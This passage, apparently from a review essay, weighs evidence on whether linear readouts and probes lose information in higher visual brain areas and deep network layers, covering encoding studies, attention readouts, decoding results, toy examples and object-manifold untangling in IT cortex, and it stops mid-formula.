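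Scores in the face and body areas also varied most between groups of photographs. People and faces produced the highest scores there, while outdoor scenes and complex backgrounds tended to produce high scores in PPA and RSC. Gao and colleagues interpret this as nonlinear processing of each area's preferred images. Selectivity could also contribute to the pattern, as the one-feature example suggests. A low score means only that a photograph's *d*ᵢ is close to average. A photograph whose slopes exactly matched the mean slopes would have a *d*ᵢ of zero, and it could score high because zero is so far below the average.

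Two of the four participants departed from the overall order. In S2, JNE in V2 to V4 was not clearly higher than in V1. The researchers respond that V4 was significantly higher than V1 to V3, but they report this for S5, so it does not resolve the exception in S2. In S7, FFA-2 scored lower than the early and intermediate areas, although FFA-1 scored high. The researchers suggest that this reflects individual differences in how the brain processes faces. Higher areas as a group had the highest average in all four participants, so the broad trend is fairly consistent, but the finer ordering is less certain.

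*LinBridge* found a similar rise with a different slope-based measure. This is weak corroboration because the study came from the same laboratory and used the same participants and another version of CLIP.

### An earlier study of hearing

Researchers had already used Jacobians to study nonlinearity in the auditory system. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (2020), Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of five epilepsy patients listening to stories. They fitted a linear model and a convolutional network to each electrode, using a spectrogram, which gives the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. They compared Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, with the superior temporal gyrus, which lies mostly beyond it.

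The network's advantage over the linear model averaged 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus, measured in R² after adjusting for noise. The researchers also measured several kinds of change in the slopes. "Shape change", which reflects how many different patterns the slopes form, was higher in the superior temporal gyrus (46.8, compared with 38.8 in Heschl's gyrus). "Gain change", the standard deviation of the slopes' overall magnitude, did not differ significantly between the two areas.

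Gain change is the closest of these measures to JNE. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* also uses it, and defines it as the standard deviation of the norm of the slopes over time. JNE also ends with the standard deviation of a norm, but it subtracts the mean slopes first and sums absolute values.

In the auditory study, the nonlinear model's advantage grew from one area to the next while this kind of statistic stayed level. In the visual study, JNE grew while the two encoders remained about equally accurate. A rise in JNE therefore does not by itself show that a nonlinear readout predicts better.

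Gao and colleagues write that in higher areas the encoder "must employ more nonlinear mappings" to predict responses. The nonlinear encoder's slopes did vary more there, but the linear encoder predicted almost as well with fixed slopes. Some of the variation may be in the slopes for combinations of features that hardly differ between real photographs. Those slopes could change a great deal with little effect on the predictions.

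### Gain

JNE also depends on how strongly a voxel responds. If the predicted response to every photograph doubles, all the slopes and their distances from the mean double, and so does JNE, even though the shape of the response has not changed.

One of the paper's simulations unintentionally shows that JNE tracks amplitude. The researchers multiplied random slopes by the absolute value of a sine curve, and JNE's correlation with that factor was at least 0.99 once they used 100 or more samples. The simulation also shows what they intended, that JNE is stable in small samples.

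Gao and colleagues acknowledge that JNE mixes gain with nonlinearity. They keep differences in amplitude because these may reflect real differences between neurons, and they put all features and measured responses on a common scale before fitting. For participant S1, they also recomputed JNE in two versions that standardise the slopes across features, which should remove much of the effect of gain. These versions correlated with the original at 0.95 and 0.92 across voxels, which is good evidence that gain does not explain most of the pattern in that participant.

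Their theoretical argument is less convincing. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

JNE = √(1 − 2/π) · √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where *w* holds the voxel's weights in the last step, and Σ describes how the slopes of the hidden units vary together across photographs. They point out that the weights of two voxels are almost never exact multiples of each other, so two voxels rarely differ in gain alone. But voxels can differ in gain and in other ways at the same time, and in this formula doubling *w* still doubles JNE.

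### A low score in V1

Both encoders take CLIP's last layer as input. A low JNE in V1 therefore means that the fitted response is closer to linear in that embedding, which is itself a highly nonlinear function of the image. This result does not conflict with the compressive summation in V1, or with the conclusion of Vu and colleagues that nonlinearities in V1 affect both the accuracy and the interpretation of encoding models. Those studies measured nonlinearity relative to features much closer to the image.

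The last layer is also a poor choice of features for V1. Earlier work cited in *BrainSCUBA* (2023) found that late layers match higher areas in CLIP too. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) added features from earlier layers to the last layer of DINOv2, another vision transformer. All of the improvement came from better prediction of early visual areas, so the last layer alone had been missing information needed to predict them.

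Poor prediction can lower JNE directly. When a least-squares model is well calibrated, the standard deviation of its predictions is √R² times that of the measured responses. If two voxels' predicted responses have the same shape, but one voxel has an R² of 0.4 and the other 0.1, the first voxel's predictions vary twice as much, so its slopes and JNE are twice as large. This could explain part of the gap between V1 and higher areas.

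The standardised versions of JNE should correct for this effect, and their agreement with the original suggests that it is not the main cause in S1. They cannot correct for information missing from the embedding. If V1 responds nonlinearly to fine detail that CLIP's last layer discards, an encoder built on that layer cannot reveal the nonlinearity.

### From the embedding back to the image

Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that JNE can approximate the nonlinearity of the whole path from image to BOLD response. Their argument uses the chain rule, which splits the slope of the response with respect to the pixels into two factors:

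slope of response on pixels = (slope of response on features) × (slope of features on pixels)

JNE measures variation in the first factor. The second factor comes from CLIP and is the same for every voxel, so the researchers conclude that differences between voxels depend only on the first. They also assume that CLIP's features partly approximate the activity of neurons.

However, the second factor changes from one photograph to the next. Suppose one feature equals the square of a photograph's contrast *c*, and a voxel's response is three times that feature. The slope on the feature is always 3, so JNE is zero. But the response is strongly nonlinear in the image, because its slope on contrast is 6*c*, which rises from 0.6 at a contrast of 0.1 to 6 at a contrast of 1.

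Comparing voxels does not remove the problem, because each voxel weights the features differently. A second voxel might depend on a feature that equals *c* itself. Its JNE would also be zero, but its response would be linear in contrast. Two voxels with the same JNE can therefore differ greatly in how nonlinearly they depend on the image.

### Support for the claim

Gao and colleagues describe their brain results as preliminary evidence that the method is feasible. They note that JNE includes nonlinearity from blood flow, which standard fMRI cannot fully separate from neural activity, and that fMRI also combines feedforward and feedback signals. JNE depends on the encoder's architecture and the set of images, and they recommend testing it with other networks, training methods and stimuli. They did not exhaustively test how the number, position and type of activation functions affect JNE,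 or track it during training. They also set no threshold for calling a voxel linear, so the scores support only relative comparisons.

The study supports premise 2 by showing that a nonlinear encoder's slopes vary more in higher areas when the features come from CLIP's last layer. This is a tendency across four people, with exceptions in individual areas. The study supports premise 1 less strongly, because V1's score is well above zero and comes from features poorly suited to V1.

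The claim compares linear readouts from early and late layers of a model, but Gao and colleagues used the same late layer of CLIP for every brain area, so they could not test whether linear readouts become less adequate with depth. In their most relevant result for late layers, a weighted sum of last-layer activations predicted responses in higher areas almost as well as a nonlinear encoder did.

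## Do nonlinear readouts predict higher visual areas better than linear ones?

Nonlinear readouts can predict higher visual areas somewhat better than linear ones if they can select which parts of the image to use. Small neural networks without this ability have shown little or no advantage in recent studies. The two encoders in Gao and colleagues' study scored almost equally, but neither could select locations, because CLIP gave them a single vector for the whole photograph.

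These comparisons are directly relevant to premise 2. If responses in higher areas contain structure that no weighted sum of network features captures, a more flexible readout of the same features should predict those responses better, and the improvement should be larger in higher areas than in early ones.

### Early nonlinear encoders

One early result fitted this expectation. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *A visual encoding model based on deep neural networks and transfer learning*, reused the 1,750 photographs and brain recordings from Kay and colleagues' identification experiment. They took features from AlexNet and replaced the usual linear readout with two trained layers. This nonlinear readout predicted responses significantly better in V3, V4 and the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects, but there was no significant difference in V1 and V2.

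However, the two readouts also differed in how they were trained. Zhang and colleagues trained the nonlinear one on all of an area's voxels together and gave noisy voxels less weight, but fitted the linear one to each voxel separately. The linear readout was more accurate for the best-predicted voxels in V1 to V3, and the researchers suspect that the nonlinear one overfitted there.

In *GaborNet Visual Encoding*, Cui, Qiao and colleagues (2021) used the same recordings and found almost the opposite pattern. They trained a small network directly on pixels, with Gabor filters in its first layer. It predicted V1 best but only matched earlier models in higher areas. Since this network learns its own features, its scores don't isolate the effect of the readout. The Natural Scenes Dataset, with about five times as many photographs per person, has since allowed better tests.

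### A readout that chooses where to look

A linear readout of a vision transformer's patch embeddings gives each position its own fixed weights. But a face can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so the patches that matter for predicting the response of a face-selective brain area change from one photograph to the next.

In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, the researchers tested an attention readout that can follow the face. For one brain area, it works as follows:

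1. DINOv2, which stays frozen, turns the photograph into 961 patch embeddings, one for each cell of a 31-by-31 grid.
2. The readout adds a code for each patch's position to its embedding. The result is the patch's key, *k*ᵢ.
3. It compares every key with a query *q*, a vector that it has learned for this brain area. Softmax turns the match scores into weights: *a*ᵢ = softmax(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors.
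4. It averages the patches' vectors using these weights.
5. A feedforward step and a final linear map turn the average into a predicted response for each voxel in the area.

If the weights *a*ᵢ were the same for every photograph, the average would be linear in the patch embeddings. Here, the weights depend on the embeddings they multiply. The readout is nonlinear because the image determines which locations it draws on.

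Suppose every photograph has two patches, one with a face and one with background, and a voxel's response equals the brightness of the face. A linear readout that receives the brightness of both patches and the location of the face can't use the location to select which brightness to output.

| Position of face | Brightness, left | Brightness, right | Response | Best linear prediction | Attention prediction |
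|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Right | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Left | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.99 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.99 |

Giving more weight to the left patch's brightness improves the prediction when the face is on the left and worsens it equally when the face is on the right. The best linear readout therefore predicts 3 every time, although it has all the information it needs. The attention readout in the last column has a query that scores the face 5 and the background 0. It puts 99.3% of the weight on the face and reads off the brightness there.

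### Attention scores by area

The researchers fitted attention and linear readouts to data from the same four Natural Scenes Dataset participants that Gao and colleagues studied. The readouts predicted responses at points on the cortical surface, which play the same role as voxels. The scores below are the shares of explainable variance that the readouts explained in held-out data, using DINOv2 features.

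| Readout | S1 | S2 | S5 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, class token only | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Linear, one fixed spatial map per area | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Linear, ridge regression on the full feature map | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Attention, one query per area | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Attention, one query per voxel | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

With one query per area, attention scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than ridge regression. The gain came mainly from category-selective areas, as expected from premise 2.

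The attention maps suggest that the readout attended to relevant content. For participant S1, 79% of the most-attended pixels for FFA-1 belonged to faces, and 61% of those for EBA belonged to bodies. The match was weaker elsewhere, such as for FFA-2 in S7, where only 20% of these pixels belonged to faces.

But using a single query per area puts early areas at a disadvantage. All the voxels in an area share one attention map, although each early voxel responds to its own small part of the image. For the upper (dorsal) part of V2 in the left hemisphere, the map covered the lower right of every photograph. When the researchers gave each voxel its own query, nearly all the further improvement was in early areas, and attention then beat ridge regression in almost every area. So the gain was concentrated in higher areas partly because all the voxels in an area shared one query.

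The gain in early areas may have little to do with nonlinearity. Attention to a fixed location is a linear operation, so ridge regression could in principle learn the same weights. But ridge regression has to estimate about 900 million parameters, compared with about 50 million for attention with one query per voxel.

How much a nonlinear readout helps in a given brain area also depends on the features. With one query per area, attention beat ridge regression by 0.01 to 0.03 on features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and by 0 to 0.03 on CLIP features.

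### Routing compared with other nonlinearity

If higher areas just need a more flexible readout, a small neural network should help as well. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared several readouts on data from all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and from THINGS-fMRI, in which three people each saw 8,640 training photographs of objects. Its scores are correlations adjusted for the noise ceiling, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of variance above.

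| Readout | Features | NSD | THINGS-fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ridge regression | All positions | 0.693 | 0.458 |
| Linear, low-rank | Average over positions | 0.623 | 0.370 |
| Small network, one participant | Average over positions | 0.625 | 0.390 |
| Small network, shared across participants | Average over positions | 0.658 | 0.403 |
| Attention, one participant | All positions | 0.677 | 0.461 |
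| Attention, shared across participants | All positions | 0.723 | 0.487 |

The low-rank linear readout and the small network for one participant are the most closely matched pair. Both start from the same averaged features and have a similar number of parameters, but the low-rank readout applies two linear maps in a row, while the small network has a hidden nonlinear layer. That layer improved the score by only 0.002 on NSD and 0.020 on THINGS-fMRI.

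Averaging over positions probably mattered much more. The full linear readout beat the low-rank one by 0.070 on NSD and 0.088 on THINGS-fMRI, although some of this difference may come from the low-rank constraint. A small network, however flexible, can't recover where anything was in the image if it receives only the average.

The attention readout keeps that information and has no hidden fully connected layer, so nearly all its nonlinearity comes from the routing. Even so, when fitted to one participant at a time, it scored 0.016 below the full linear readout on NSD and only 0.003 above it on THINGS-fMRI.

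This seems to conflict with the gains of 0.04 to 0.06 from attention on the same NSD recordings. One possible reason is that Gokce and colleagues fitted a separate attention readout to each area, whereas the earlier study trained one readout for all of a participant's areas. They also included the four participants who missed some sessions, so their data were noisier on average.

With the attention step shared across participants, the attention readout beat the full linear readout by 0.030 on NSD and 0.029 on THINGS-fMRI. The shared version was trained on all participants' data, but the comparison has no linear readout trained that way. Sharing also improved the small network, which uses no routing, by 0.033 on NSD, so some of shared attention's lead probably comes from the extra data.

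Gokce and colleagues report these readout scores only as averages over areas. The averages support a modest advantage for attention readouts in visual cortex as a whole, but we can't tell from them whether the advantage is larger in higher areas.

### Results from decoding

In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026) did the reverse of an encoding study. They predicted a photograph's CLIP embedding from a participant's voxels, then checked which of about 980 test photographs had the closest embedding. A linear decoder picked the right photograph 24.3% of the time, compared with 20.9% for an otherwise similar decoder with nonlinear layers and about 0.1% for guessing.

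Both decoders used a contrastive objective, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the right photograph's embedding than to the others. Ridge regression, which minimises squared error, reached only 15.8%. Ciferri and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than nonlinearity. Some of the difference may come from pooling participants, because the linear contrastive decoder fell to 18.8% when trained separately for each person.

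They also tested groups of areas separately:

| Areas | Linear decoder | Nonlinear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V4 and lateral occipital | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Face areas | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Body areas | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Scene areas | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Word area | 9.3% | 6.8% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs and participants, but the linear decoder had the higher average in every group. There was no sign that the gap narrowed in higher areas, where the nonlinear decoder should do best if premise 2 is correct.

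This is weaker evidence about encoding, because voxels can predict an embedding better or worse than the embedding predicts the voxels. Ciferri and colleagues also limit their conclusion to data with one averaged response per stimulus, and acknowledge that other nonlinear designs might do better.

### Averaging over neurons

Ciferri and colleagues suggest that linear decoders do well because fMRI averages over many neurons. Each neuron may respond nonlinearly, but averaging over space and time smooths out much of the nonlinearity.

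Suppose a voxel contains ten neurons, and each switches from silent (0) to fully active (1) when the contrast passes a threshold. If the thresholds are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the average activity is 0.3 at 30% contrast and 0.6 at 60%. Each neuron's response is sharply nonlinear, but the average rises in even steps of 0.1 that approximate a straight line.

The explanation draws on *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* (Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues, 2023). They fitted linear and nonlinear models to fMRI recordings of 700 people at rest and used them to predict each moment of activity from earlier ones. The best linear model was more accurate than every nonlinear one. Their simulations showed that averaging over space and time, measurement noise and limited data can hide the nonlinearity of individual neurons.

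These participants weren't looking at photographs, so the study tests how brain activity develops over time, not how it depends on an image. Averaging also doesn't always remove nonlinearity. If all ten neurons in the example had a threshold of 50%, their average would jump as abruptly as each neuron does. Real voxels average over a very large number of neurons and still show compressive summation, which is nonlinear.

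Voxel averaging and measurement noise also limit what we can learn about probes from fMRI, because a probe can use the exact activation of every unit in a layer. Even if a linear readout were enough to predict every voxel in a face area, a late network layer could still contain structure that only a nonlinear probe can read.

### Sample size and noise

A nonlinear readout can also lose because it has more to estimate. In ordinary least squares with many more photographs than weights, each extra weight adds roughly σ²/*n* to the average squared error on new photographs. Here σ² is the noise variance and *n* is the number of training photographs. If a nonlinear component accounts for a share *g* of the response variance and takes *k* extra weights to fit, adding it improves predictions only if

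*g* > *k*σ²/*n*

where σ² is also a share of the response variance. In a voxel with a noise ceiling of 36%, the average that Allen and colleagues report, σ² is 0.64. A nonlinear component worth 2% of the variance then justifies about 280 extra weights with 9,000 photographs, but only about 55 with 1,750. A readout with a weight for every product of two CLIP features, including squares, would need 295,296. Ridge penalties reduce this cost, as does sharing weights across voxels, but they don't remove the trade-off.

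*Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much data nonlinear models need to outperform linear ones. Nonlinear classifiers (support vector machines with nonlinear kernels) began to outperform linear ones at about 1,000 training images for handwritten digits and about 4,000 for clothing. In predicting people's age and sex from brain scans, linear and nonlinear models performed about equally well at every sample size tested, up to several thousand people.

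Those brain scans differ greatly from responses to photographs, and the crossover point depends on the task. But the results from digits and clothing show that linear and nonlinear models can perform equally well in a small sample even when the data contain useful nonlinear structure.

Gokce and colleagues' results on three other datasets suggest that noise also affects which readout predicts better. Each dataset has 22,248 training photographs, each shown once. For recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of two macaques, attention fitted to one animal at a time scored 0.844, compared with 0.801 for the full linear readout. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, attention scored 0.410 and the linear readout 0.453. Attention also scored slightly lower than the linear readout on a dataset recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The average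 noise ceiling was 0.98 for the macaque recordings, 0.35 for MEG and 0.30 for EEG.

The same number of photographs was therefore enough for attention to give better predictions in the cleanest data but not in the noisiest. The MEG and EEG sensors also average over far more neurons than the implanted electrodes do, which could explain this pattern as well as noise does.

Gokce and colleagues also varied the number of photographs. On THINGS-fMRI, the linear readout was best with little data, but the attention readout overtook it as the data increased. They estimate from the trend on NSD that the linear readout's score would level off at about 0.8 even with unlimited photographs, and suggest that a more expressive readout might help more at that point than further data. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the photographs available, so it is only weak evidence that a linear readout misses something.

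But a nonlinear readout doesn't always need more data than a linear one. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, an attention readout trained on 2,200 photographs matched or beat ridge regression trained on the full set in three of the four participants. In the fourth, S1, it needed 4,400 photographs. The attention readout has far fewer parameters to learn than ridge regression because it reuses one query for a whole area.

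### Choosing a readout for the question

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should choose a readout based on what they want to find out. Researchers can use any readout that generalizes to new data if they want to test whether an area carries any information about a set of features, or to predict its responses as accurately as possible. To interpret individual weights, they need a linear readout and features that someone can name.

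To compare feature spaces, researchers need a readout of limited power. A powerful one could compute late-layer features from early-layer ones and hide the difference between the layers. The attention readout doesn't seem to do this much, since later DINOv2 layers still predicted higher areas best. But it can change a close ranking. In S7, ridge regression scored slightly higher with CLIP features than with DINOv2 features (0.38 vs. 0.37), while attention with one query per area scored higher with DINOv2 features than with CLIP features (0.42 vs. 0.38).

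Another common argument for linear decoders is that they approximate what the next brain area could extract. Ivanova and colleagues consider this approximation too strict, because neurons can combine their inputs nonlinearly, but also too generous, because a linear decoder can use signals that no neuron uses. For example, it can decode the orientation of stripes partly from large-scale biases across V1 voxels that are distinct from the activity of orientation-selective columns.

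Ivanova and colleagues recommend measuring a readout's complexity instead of only asking whether it is linear. They suggest measures such as the number of parameters, the length of the readout's shortest description, and the number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Attention with one query per area has about 28 million parameters and ridge regression has about 900 million, so attention is much simpler by parameter count. This measure is crude, as they point out, because a nonlinear readout can often express more than a linear one with the same number of parameters. Still, better predictions from attention don't imply that higher areas require a more complex readout.

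Testing premise 2 requires comparing a linear and a nonlinear readout that have the same features, training data and degree of sharing across voxels and participants, with each area scored separately. The low-rank readout and the small network come closest to this, but their scores are averaged over areas and their features retain no information about location.

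## If a response is nonlinear in the image, will a linear probe miss what it represents?

A response that is nonlinear in the image can make a property linearly decodable, so a linear probe will not necessarily miss it. Conclusion 4 therefore would not follow even if premises 1 to 3 were all true. Those premises describe how a response arises from an image, whereas a linear probe predicts a property from the responses.

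### Edge strength from two filters

Suppose a layer has two striped filters at the same place in the image, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. For an edge of strength *r* and phase φ (the position of its light and dark bands relative to the filters), their outputs are

*a* = *r* cos φ

*b* = *r* sin φ

Let weak edges have a strength of 1 and strong edges a strength of 2, with every phase equally likely. Four of the phases look like this:

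| Phase | Weak edge: *a*, *b* | Strong edge: *a*, *b* | Weak edge: *a*² + *b*² | Strong edge: *a*² + *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 90° | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 180° | −1, 0 | −2, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 270° | 0, −1 | 0, −2 | 1 | 4 |

A linear probe gives each edge the score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *k*. Over all phases, *a* and *b* average zero for both weak and strong edges, so the average score is *k* for both, whatever the weights. Linear regression therefore sets both weights to zero and predicts a strength of 1.5 for every edge.

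A well-placed threshold does a little better. Weak edges never push *a* above 1, so the rule "strong if *a* is above 1" classifies all of them correctly. But it identifies only a third of strong edges, those whose phase is within 60° of zero. The rule is right two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing, and no other linear rule on *a* and *b* beats it.

If the next layer computes *a*² + *b*², the result is *r*² at every phase, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Any threshold between 1 and 4 then separates the edges perfectly.

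The new unit is a small version of the Gabor energy model of V1. A linear probe can read edge strength from this unit, even though the unit is nonlinear in the pixels. A linear probe for edge strength fails on the two filter outputs, which are linear in the pixels.

ReLUs would also work in place of squaring. A layer could use four units to keep the positive parts of *a*, −*a*, *b* and −*b*, which add up to |*a*| + |*b*|. This sum always lies between *r* and 1.41*r*, so it is at most 1.41 for a weak edge and at least 2 for a strong one. A linear probe on the four units therefore also makes no mistakes.

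A similar step may occur again later in the visual system. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (Sharpee, 2016) describes V4 neurons selective for pairs of even- and odd-symmetric profiles along curved contours, much like the two filters here.

Recordings from V1 also show that an early area can hold information that a linear readout doesn't fully capture. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, two monkeys saw a striped pattern and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range. The categories differ in spread, as weak and strong edges do. The V1 recordings contained both linear and nonlinear information about the category.

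### "Exactly one" from two labels

A layer can also be highly nonlinear in the image and make two properties linearly decodable, but not a third. Suppose a late layer has a unit *x* that equals 1 if the photograph contains a face and 0 otherwise, and a unit *y* that does the same for dogs. A threshold of 0.5 on *x* always detects faces correctly, and the same threshold on *y* always detects dogs correctly. But no linear probe on *x* and *y* alone can always tell whether the photograph contains exactly one of the two, a combination called "exclusive or", or XOR.

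Write the probe's score as *S*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *k*. It would have to be positive for a face alone or a dog alone, and negative for neither or both. But for any weights

*S*(1, 0) + *S*(0, 1) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*k* = *S*(0, 0) + *S*(1, 1)

Two positive numbers cannot have the same sum as two negative ones, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. The best one classifies three. If the layer had a third unit for the product *xy*, a linear probe could compute *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise.

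Whether the original layer represents "exactly one" depends partly on what we mean by "represents". The layer's two activations fully determine the answer, but a later stage still has to compute it.

Researchers can check whether a real population already contains units for such combinations by fitting a linear decoder to the combination itself. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* fits separate linear decoders for colour, shape and their XOR.

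The two examples fill three of the four possible combinations, and brightness fills the last:

| | Linear probe succeeds | Linear probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Units linear in the pixels | Average brightness, from a unit that adds up the pixels | Edge strength, from *a* and *b* |
| Units nonlinear in the pixels | Edge strength, from *a*² + *b*² | Exactly one of face and dog, from *x* and *y* |

A linear probe can succeed even when the units' responses are nonlinear in the image, and its failure doesn't imply that those responses are nonlinear.

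### Untangling

These toy examples don't show whether linear readouts work better or worse in later visual areas. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, an influential account, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue that they work better for recognizing objects, because the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, gradually turns the image into a form that a linear readout can use.

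The retina sends the brain the activity of about a million cells, so one glimpse of a face is a point in a space with a million dimensions. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point traces out a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. Recognising the face means telling its manifold apart from those of all other objects, and a linear readout can do this only if a flat boundary separates them.

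A linear probe can miss information that is present in the retina's responses. DiCarlo and Cox compare the manifolds of two faces, meaning the sets of responses to each face across different views, to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets don't cross, so the responses contain enough information to tell the faces apart, but no flat boundary separates them. Later visual areas flatten the sheets and pull them apart, so a linear probe can then distinguish the faces.

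Flattening requires nonlinear operations, because a linear map can't make objects linearly separable if they weren't already. DiCarlo and Cox suggest several mechanisms. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which spreads the responses over many more dimensions, and divisive normalization can bend the space. Normalization is also one of the steps that Kay and colleagues needed to predict voxel responses from images. It can thus make responses harder to predict linearly from the image while making objects easier to tell apart linearly from those responses.

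DiCarlo and Cox point out that recognition can be described as a very complicated decision applied to the retina's output, or as a series of transformations followed by a simple decision. They consider the difference largely a matter of terminology. For someone fitting a probe, though, it matters where the computation happens, because the probe does not have to repeat what earlier layers have already done.

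To illustrate the idea, DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 V1 neurons as Gabor filters with firing thresholds, and applied them to images of two faces that varied in pose, position, size and lighting. The two faces' manifolds stayed tangled in the simulated V1 responses but were separated in the responses of 500 simulated IT neurons. However, they assigned the IT neurons their preferences for identity and pose, because nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation therefore shows what an untangled population would look like, but recordings are needed to test whether IT is one.

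### Recordings from IT

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) ran the most direct early test in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*. Two monkeys looked at 77 grey-scale pictures from eight groups, including human faces, vehicles and foods, while the researchers recorded from more than 300 sites in IT. They counted the spikes at each site between 100 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared and trained linear classifiers on the counts.

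| Task | 100 sites | 256 sites | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 8 groups | 81% | 94% | 12.5% |
| Which of 77 objects | 49% | 72% | 1.3% |

These scores are for single presentations held out from training. With more than 64 sites, nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones, although given conclusion 4, we would expect the largest benefit in IT.

A classifier could reach high scores by matching simple image details. To rule this out, Hung and colleagues trained a classifier on objects at one size and position and tested it on the same objects enlarged, shrunk or moved. Performance fell by less than 10%. They argue that V1 could also distinguish the original pictures, but that a classifier trained on V1 would not transfer to the altered ones. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

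Hung and colleagues could also decode an object's approximate size and position from IT. This fits the untangling account, in which IT flattens each object's manifold but preserves where a point lies on it. If each manifold had shrunk to a point, only the object's identity could be decoded.

However, accuracy became substantially worse when Hung and colleagues replaced the eight meaningful groups with random sets of objects. IT doesn't make every label equally easy for a linear classifier, so success with faces and vehicles doesn't show that the classifier would succeed with every property.

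In a larger study, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015, *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*) tested whether linear readouts of IT also reproduce which recognition tasks people find easy or hard. They placed 64 three-dimensional objects on random natural backgrounds and varied the objects' position, size and pose to produce 5,760 images. They had 104 people sort these images in 64 tests, which ranged from telling animals from other things to telling one face from seven others.

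The researchers showed the same images to two monkeys, at least 28 times each, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They fitted linear classifiers to the average firing rates and computed how accurate each area's classifiers would be on each of the 64 tests. Then they correlated these predicted scores with the human ones. One person's scores typically correlated with the whole group's at 0.93. The correlations for predictions from about 100 or more IT sites fell within the range for individual people, while those for V4, simulated V1 and raw pixels fell below it.

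V4 neurons cover smaller parts of the visual field than IT neurons, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so Majaj and colleagues ran a follow-up with 32 tests that kept every object at the centre of the image. The IT predictions correlated with human scores at 0.87 and the V4 predictions at −0.20. The V4 predictions were more accurate than people on 12 of the tests, mostly those in which objects varied little, so low accuracy doesn't explain the mismatch. The tasks that were easy using V4 responses differed from those that were easy for people, which suggests that V4 responses are more tangled for tasks that involve large changes in view.

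This comparison assumes that monkeys and people recognise objects similarly, and the V1 responses were simulated. But the rise in linear separability also occurs in rats. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) tested whether the responses of single neurons could distinguish two objects across 23 views of each. Linear separability increased from V1 to LL, a higher visual area. The researchers measured linear separability separately from the total information about the object, because a neuron can carry that information in a form that a linear decoder can't easily use.

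*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020) applies this account to convolutional networks, and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) describes how successive layers can make inseparable manifolds separable. If premise 3 is right and vision models share the brain's hierarchy, linear probes for object category should therefore improve with depth.

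### When IT is the tangled area

Linear decoders don't succeed on everything in IT. They did badly on recordings, first published in 2013, that *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, 2016) analysed. Monkeys searched for a target picture in a sequence and had to respond when it appeared. Each of four pictures was shown with each of the four as the target, giving 16 conditions: four matches and 12 non-matches.

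The researchers compared recordings from 164 neurons in IT and 164 in perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT. They tried to decode whether the picture on the screen was the target. On IT, a linear decoder did significantly worse than a nonlinear one. On perirhinal cortex, the linear decoder did about as well as the nonlinear one had on IT. The two areas seemed to hold similar amounts of this information, but IT held much of it in a form that a linear decoder couldn't use.

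The reason is similar to the "exactly one" problem. With only two pictures, A and B, a match means seeing A while looking for A, or seeing B while looking for B. If one unit signals the picture on the screen and another signals the target, a match is the opposite of XOR, and a linear decoder fails on XOR and its opposite alike.

The same holds with four pictures. Suppose every neuron's response is the sum of one term for the picture seen and another for the picture being looked for (the target). Each picture is seen once among the four matches and three times among the 12 non-matches, and each is the target equally often. Each neuron's average response is therefore the same for matches and non-matches, and so is the average of any weighted sum of these neurons.

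Pagan and colleagues showed that a quadratic decoder, which can also use squares and products of responses, recovers most of the missing information. For a vector of responses **r**, its score is

score = Σᵢ λᵢ(**e**ᵢ · **r**)² + **m** · **r** + *k*

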